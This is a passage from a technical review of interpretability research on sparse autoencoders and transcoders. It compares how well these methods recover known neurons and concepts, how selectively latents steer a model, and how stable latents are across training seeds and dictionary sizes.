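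Keeping the normalization scale fixed while pruning made circuits much larger. It improved answers to same-gender prompts in a larger model but worsened them in a smaller one, so it isn't a full solution. A commenter suggested switching off many different random sets of unneeded nodes, or sets chosen to cause the most damage, which should make a circuit fail if it depends on one convenient set of cancellations.

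### Testing transcoders on known neurons

These failures don't show whether transcoders usually do better or worse than SAEs. To test this, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) built a five-layer language model and trained it on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active at each word and sets the others to zero. Its output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, exactly the structure that an SAE assumes. Most neurons also seem to have a clear meaning. In an automated test of whether a description could predict when a neuron was active, the average score was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same language-modeling performance.

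They trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents. The SAE learned to reconstruct the MLP's output, and the transcoder learned to predict that output from the MLP's input. They then found the decoder direction most similar to each neuron's true output vector and averaged the cosine similarities over all neurons.

| Sparsity method | Transcoder: similarity | SAE: similarity | Transcoder: error | SAE: error |
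|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 4 | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| TopK, K = 8 | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| TopK, K = 16 | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| BatchTopK, K = 8 | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Matryoshka, K = 8 | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

The transcoder did best in every comparison, although its task looks harder because it isn't given the output it has to predict. Korznikov and colleagues argue that an SAE can learn directions that merely help reconstruct the output, while a transcoder must also account for which inputs produce it. This is an advantage of modeling computation over describing activations.

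With K = 8, the transcoder was still some way from fully recovering the layer's units. Its error was about 1% of the output's variance, but its average similarity was 0.709, about the same as an even mixture of two orthogonal directions has with each of them (0.707). Some neurons may have had much better matches than others, but nearly perfect prediction clearly didn't require finding all of the layer's own units. The test also favored transcoders, because the real layer had almost the same form as the transcoder. It covered one layer at a time, so it didn't test for shortcuts across layers.

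The results are less encouraging in ordinary language models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many latents were close copies of single MLP neurons. In late layers, these copies typically accounted for about half of all latent activity. On a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's Jacobian. The neuron copies alone matched that figure, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. Only about 20,400 of another transcoder's roughly 256,000 latents reappeared when it was retrained from a new random seed, and 62% of the latents that reappeared were neuron copies.

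The Jacobian comparison favors neuron copies to some extent. An MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron, so a latent for a concept spread over many neurons may match it poorly even if the concept is real, much as Olah warned. The retraining result doesn't have this problem. Some of the other latents are still useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents that detect particular two-word phrases, and checked whether each latent's top-activating text contained its phrase. It did for 76% of phrases with transcoder latents, and for almost none with single neurons. They are still unsure whether the model itself represents these phrases as separate concepts.

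## How can one tell whether a separation is in the model or only in the method?

A transcoder latent for a two-word phrase might match a concept in the model, or training might have produced it because phrase latents allow prediction with fewer active latents. The texts that activate the latent would look the same in both cases. To help distinguish them, researchers can start from text whose concepts they chose, and check what each latent changes in the model as well as what activates it.

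### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues did this with the grammar mentioned in the first section. Each sentence it generates has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. By repeating some sentences, they could set the correlation between "positive" and "science" in the training data anywhere from 0 to 1. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and trained linear probes with labels. The concepts were uncorrelated in the test sentences. Otherwise, a latent that mixed "science" with "positive" could have passed as a good detector of either.

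Their first score is the correlation, on the test sentences, between each concept and the latent that best tracks it in the training data. The probes did much better than the SAEs, as expected of a method with labels. But the probes and SpaDE, the distance-based SAE described earlier, got worse once the training correlation passed 0.5, and the probes' scores fell sharply from about 0.9. As in the foot-and-height example, labels don't fully prevent mixing.

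The exception was the *sparse shift autoencoder*, which learns from the differences between pairs of activations. Its average score held steady even at a correlation of 1, where the science sentences and the positive sentences are the same sentences and a method can separate the two concepts only by making further assumptions. Mueller and colleagues conclude that, with a well-chosen method, correlated training data do little harm until the correlation is almost complete.

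Simple classifiers could recover every concept from the latents almost perfectly. But although most latents predicted only one concept, each concept was spread over several latents. When a probe was limited to a set number of latents, it generally kept improving until it could use about ten, and with ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50.

### Steering one concept at a time

If most latents respond to a single concept, one might expect each latent to control only that concept. To test this, the researchers forced a latent in a middle layer to five times its highest training value, ran the rest of the model, and used probes on the last layer to measure how far each concept had moved. They computed two scores:

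- *Selectivity*, the score from the first section, is the change in a latent's own concept divided by the total change in all unrelated concepts.
- *Independence* describes a concept. It is the change caused by the concept's own latent divided by the total change caused by the latents for unrelated concepts.

Suppose the "past tense" latent raises past tense by 2 and positive sentiment by 1, while the "positive" latent raises positive sentiment by 4 and past tense by 2. The "past tense" latent has a selectivity of 2. But past tense has an independence of only 1, because the "positive" latent raises it as much as the "past tense" latent does.

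In the June 2026 revision of the paper, mean selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.31 for ReLU SAEs and between 0.45 and 0.84 for TopK SAEs. The score divides by a total, so these numbers are less dramatic than they sound. The grammar has eleven concept values, such as "past" and "fantasy", and eight of them are unrelated to sentiment. A sentiment latent with a selectivity of 0.3 therefore moves each unrelated value 42% as far as its target, on average, compared with 15% for a latent with a selectivity of 0.84.

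The revision steered the latents that best *detected* each concept. The original version, from December 2025, steered the ones with the largest estimated effect on the concept in the model's last layer, and the advantage of TopK disappeared:

| SAE and model | Selectivity, data correlation 0.1 | Selectivity, data correlation 0.9 | Independence, data correlation 0.1 | Independence, data correlation 0.9 |
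|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, Pythia-70M | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| ReLU, Gemma 2 2B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| TopK, Gemma 2 2B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The averages hide some good latents. The most selective latent of each SAE scored between 0.61 and 1.21.

Interference was just as strong when the concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the training data, so hedging and other effects of correlated data can't be the main cause. A lack of sparsity might explain the ReLU SAEs' poor results, since between 40% and 50% of their latents were active on a typical input, compared with about 2% or less for TopK. But it can't explain the low TopK scores in the table.

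Some of the interference may come from the model. The probes on the last layer performed at chance on each other's concepts, which Mueller and colleagues take as a sign that the interference comes from the SAEs. This result shows that the model keeps the concepts apart on ordinary sentences, but not how it should respond when steered towards one of them. Stories are usually told in the past tense, so a perfectly faithful "fantasy" latent might raise "past tense" too. Selectivity measures whether one concept can be changed without the other, so a low score counts against the SAE only if the model itself could change them separately.

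### Why effects can add up without being selective

The researchers also steered two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of each latent's separate effect. The sum predicted the combined effect almost perfectly in most cases, with an R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.93 and 1.00. They call latents whose effects add in this way *disjoint*.

Disjoint latents can still affect the same concept, even when their directions are orthogonal and their effects add exactly. Suppose the "past tense" probe is (1, 0.5), the "past tense" latent adds (1, 0) to the activation, and the "positive" latent adds (0, 1). The "past tense" latent then raises the probe's score by 1, the "positive" latent raises it by 0.5, and together they raise it by 1.5.

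Any two directions, even nearly parallel ones, would pass this test if a linear probe were applied directly to the steered activation, because their effects on the probe's output always add. In the experiment, the activation passed through several nonlinear layers before it reached the probe, so the effects were not guaranteed to add. The near-perfect sums show that those layers responded almost linearly, but they are little evidence of whether the latents overlap.

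The example also shows a limit of orthogonality penalties. They control the angles between latents, but interference depends on the angle between a latent's direction and the direction later layers use to read the *other* concept. The two angles are equal in the model that Miller and colleagues used to justify their penalty because it reads each concept along that concept's own direction, which a real network may not do.

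### Do different runs find the same latents?

Another approach is to retrain the SAE and check which latents reappear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. For each pair of SAEs, they matched latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

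By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for accuracy. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something different. So someone who trains a single SAE will miss interpretable latents that they would have found with another seed.

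Agreement fell as SAEs got larger and as more latents could be active, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, because absorption gets worse with longer training and with *fewer* active latents. They attribute it to the loss, which has many local minima where training can stop. The much higher agreement in the tests of the theory of atomic features (87% for one SAE) came from a different kind of model and a looser standard for matching, so the two results don't directly conflict.

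Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds doesn't prove that a separation is in the model. As in the tests of atomic features, SAEs with the same sparsity penalty can share the errors it causes. In the parent-and-child example, every seed might learn a parent latent that is inactive whenever the child is present.

The matching rule can also count latents as shared when they fire on different inputs. Suppose one SAE learns the true dictionary for that example and another learns the absorbing one. The parent latents have the same decoder direction, and their encoder directions, p and p − c, have a similarity of 0.707. The child latents have the same encoder direction, and their decoder directions, c and p + c, also have a similarity of 0.707. Both pairs count as shared, although the first SAE's parent latent fires whenever the child is present and the second's never does.

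Disagreement between two SAEs doesn't prove that either is wrong, since they can divide a circle into arcs at different places and describe it equally well. The disagreement therefore counts most strongly against the claim that an SAE gives the one correct list of a model's concepts. Agreement between methods with different assumptions would be better evidence that a separation is in the model than agreement between seeds. If a probe trained with labels and an SAE latent found without them pick out the same direction, at least the match isn't due to a shared sparsity penalty.

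The scores that researchers use to compare SAEs are also unstable. Chanin recomputed standard scores for the same SAE with new random seeds, compared them with the ground truth on synthetic data, and checked whether they distinguished earlier stages of training from later ones. Two scores failed badly, and the others were noisier and less able to distinguish SAEs than researchers had assumed.

### Do larger SAEs settle the matter?

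*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests whether the latents converge once the dictionary is big enough. It calls a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit splits into smaller ones. It tests atomicity with the meta-SAEs described earlier, which broke latents into parts. It tests completeness by *stitching*, which means moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error.

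Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one makes the reconstruction worse if the smaller SAE already represents the concept, because the concept's direction then counts twice. If the smaller SAE had missed the concept, the error falls. In tests on GPT-2 with eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents, added latents usually lowered the error when their cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Latents above 0.7 usually raised the error, but replacing the smaller SAE's similar latents with them lowered both the error and the number of active latents on average.

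Some of the latents swapped in from the larger SAE were narrower versions of a single old latent. Others each resembled several old latents, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". So a larger SAE adds new material, splits some old latents and combines others.

The new material is consistent with the idea of true units, since a small dictionary has to leave something out. The combined latents are harder to reconcile with it, because they mean that adding latents can move an SAE further from atomic units. The paper leaves open whether canonical units exist and recommends choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

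### Are the busiest latents the cleanest?

Most evaluations average over latents, giving each equal weight. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that a few latents supply a disproportionate share of the activation. In a typical SAE among the more than 600 they examined, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. They ranked the latents in each SAE by average share of the activation, which they call *dominance*, and compared the top quarter with the rest.

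Zhang and Wang also changed the usual test of how well a description fits a latent. Suppose a latent fires on "Socrates" and on "Los Angeles", but its description mentions only Socrates. A random sample of test texts will probably contain neither, in which case predictions based on the description will all be correct even though it omits Los Angeles. They instead gave a language model three texts on which the latent had low, medium and high activation, and asked it to put them in order using only the description. Random guessing would give the correct order one time in six.

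The model got the order right 61.8% of the time for the dominant latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was statistically significant in five of seven SAE designs and was largest for BatchTopK (5.9 percentage points) and TopK (5.1). In JumpReLU and Gated SAEs the dominant latents did slightly better, though not significantly. The overall difference is small, but it seems real because it remained after the researchers matched latents by how often they fired. Dominant latents were also less likely to fire within a single concept on synthetic data, where the concepts were known and no language model was needed as a judge.

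Dominant latents were also more redundant. In the median SAE, they had 1.64 times as many near neighbors (latents with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7) as the average latent. Some of these neighbors may be cases of what Zhang and Wang call *feature sharding*, in which several latents write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. For example, an SAE might have several latents for color in particular kinds of sentence but none for color in general. An explanation of the model's answer would then include whichever of these latents fired, and its label would describe the context as much as the color.

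Researchers found a likely case of a separation that is only in the method in an SAE for Pythia-160M. One latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together, and their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74. The researchers then added each direction to prompts where neither latent was active. Both directions raised the score of the word "aim" by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61), and the two sets of score changes had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

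This is good evidence that the two latents affect the model's output similarly in that test, but weaker evidence that the model has only one concept. "The" and "whose" both signal that a noun will follow, so a model that represented them separately might well give them similar directions and effects.

Sharding is also hard to tell apart from absorption. In the parent-and-child example, full absorption gives two latents with a decoder similarity of 0.71, very different encoder directions and no inputs in common, so it would also fit the description of sharding. Unlike in sharding, the child latent also writes a concept of its own, but one can see this only by knowing what that concept is.

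### A perfect match that never fires

In toy data, the researcher can compare each latent with the true direction, but *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that even this comparison can mislead. Bal trained a small network to store 32 concepts in eight dimensions, and the network kept 22 of the concepts. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations. A concept counted as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the concept's direction. Bal then presented each concept alone and checked whether turning off its matched latent changed the output.

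In a good SAE (K = 4), all 22 concepts counted as recovered, but two of the matched latents never fired when their concept was present, so turning them off did nothing. Both had similarities above 0.999. In a worse SAE (K = 13), 18 concepts counted as recovered, and three of those had latents that never fired. The figure of up to 77% in the paper's abstract comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matched latents never fired. Only one of those 17 had passed the 0.90 threshold for recovery, so 77% is not the failure rate among recovered concepts.

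All five silent matches in the later run occurred because the toy network had stored two concepts in opposite directions, v and −v, which saves space. A latent with direction v has an absolute similarity of 1 with both concepts. But latents can't have negative activations, so it fires for the first concept and stays at zero for the second.

The same latent can still steer the second concept. When Bal overrode the SAE and gave these latents negative values, the matched concepts moved between 143 and 310 times as far as the others did on average. A latent that is useless for detecting a concept can therefore be excellent for controlling it, so detection and steering have to be tested separately.

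The good SAE probably did represent these two concepts, though, using other latents that the matching rule overlooked because it ignored the sign. The fault therefore lies mainly in the measure of recovery. Each concept was present on 5% of inputs, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the SAE had failed to reconstruct both, and their directions had a length of about 1, its average squared error would have been at least 0.033. The reported error for SAEs of this kind was 0.011.

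A small check on GPT-2 used 83 concepts, with directions estimated from a few prompts each and a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts met the threshold, and the matched latent for one of them never fired. Seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate. A bigger concern is that a single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Either that latent mixes many things, or the estimated directions shared something unrelated to the subjects.

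Bal's easiest check is to run inputs that contain the concept and count how often the latent fires. This would also catch an absorbed latent if the inputs include the special cases where it doesn't fire. Turning the latent off and on then tests its effect. Like Jacobian matching for transcoders, this compares responses to a change.

### Finding concepts instead of acting on them

These failures matter less if one uses SAEs to discover unknown concepts, as Peng and colleagues recommend. They sort the evidence by whether the researcher already knows the concept, and the best-known negative results all start from a known one. Across 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained directly on the model's activations. In another evaluation, which used 500 concepts, prompting steered the model better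 than an SAE did. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it would give SAE research lower priority.

An SAE is at a disadvantage on these tasks because its reconstruction leaves out some of what the activation contains, so a classifier that reads the latents has less information. Prompting also benefits from language models' extensive training in following instructions. Mueller and colleagues' results with probes agree with these findings, and they too recommend using labels when one knows which concepts to look for.

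But a probe can't propose a concept that nobody has thought of. For that, Peng and colleagues cite studies in which the concept is the answer to the research question. In one, researchers used SAE latents to suggest candidates for what makes people click on news headlines, such as economic inequality or protest. In another, researchers looked for the concepts that a language model represents while it does addition or after it writes the first line of a poem. Researchers may be familiar with a concept found this way but not have known that it mattered to their question.

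The defense works best when the question is about the data. Suppose a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. The researcher can ask people to label new headlines for surprise and check whether the pattern holds. If it does, it no longer matters whether the latent missed some expressions of surprise or whether training with another seed would have produced it. The check has to use new headlines because testing 30,000 latents unrelated to clicks at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 1,500 false positives.

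If the question is about the model, the discovery still has to be tested inside the model. A latent that is active during addition might be one entry in a lookup table that only the transcoder has. Interventions can support or weaken this hypothesis, but the researcher is then acting on a known concept, so all the difficulties with steering and detection apply again.

SAEs also give much better evidence that a model represents a concept than that it doesn't. If 35% of the latents in one SAE are missing from eight others, the lack of a latent for deception in any one of them is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. This instability is partly an advantage, because training several SAEs and pooling their latents would give more candidates.
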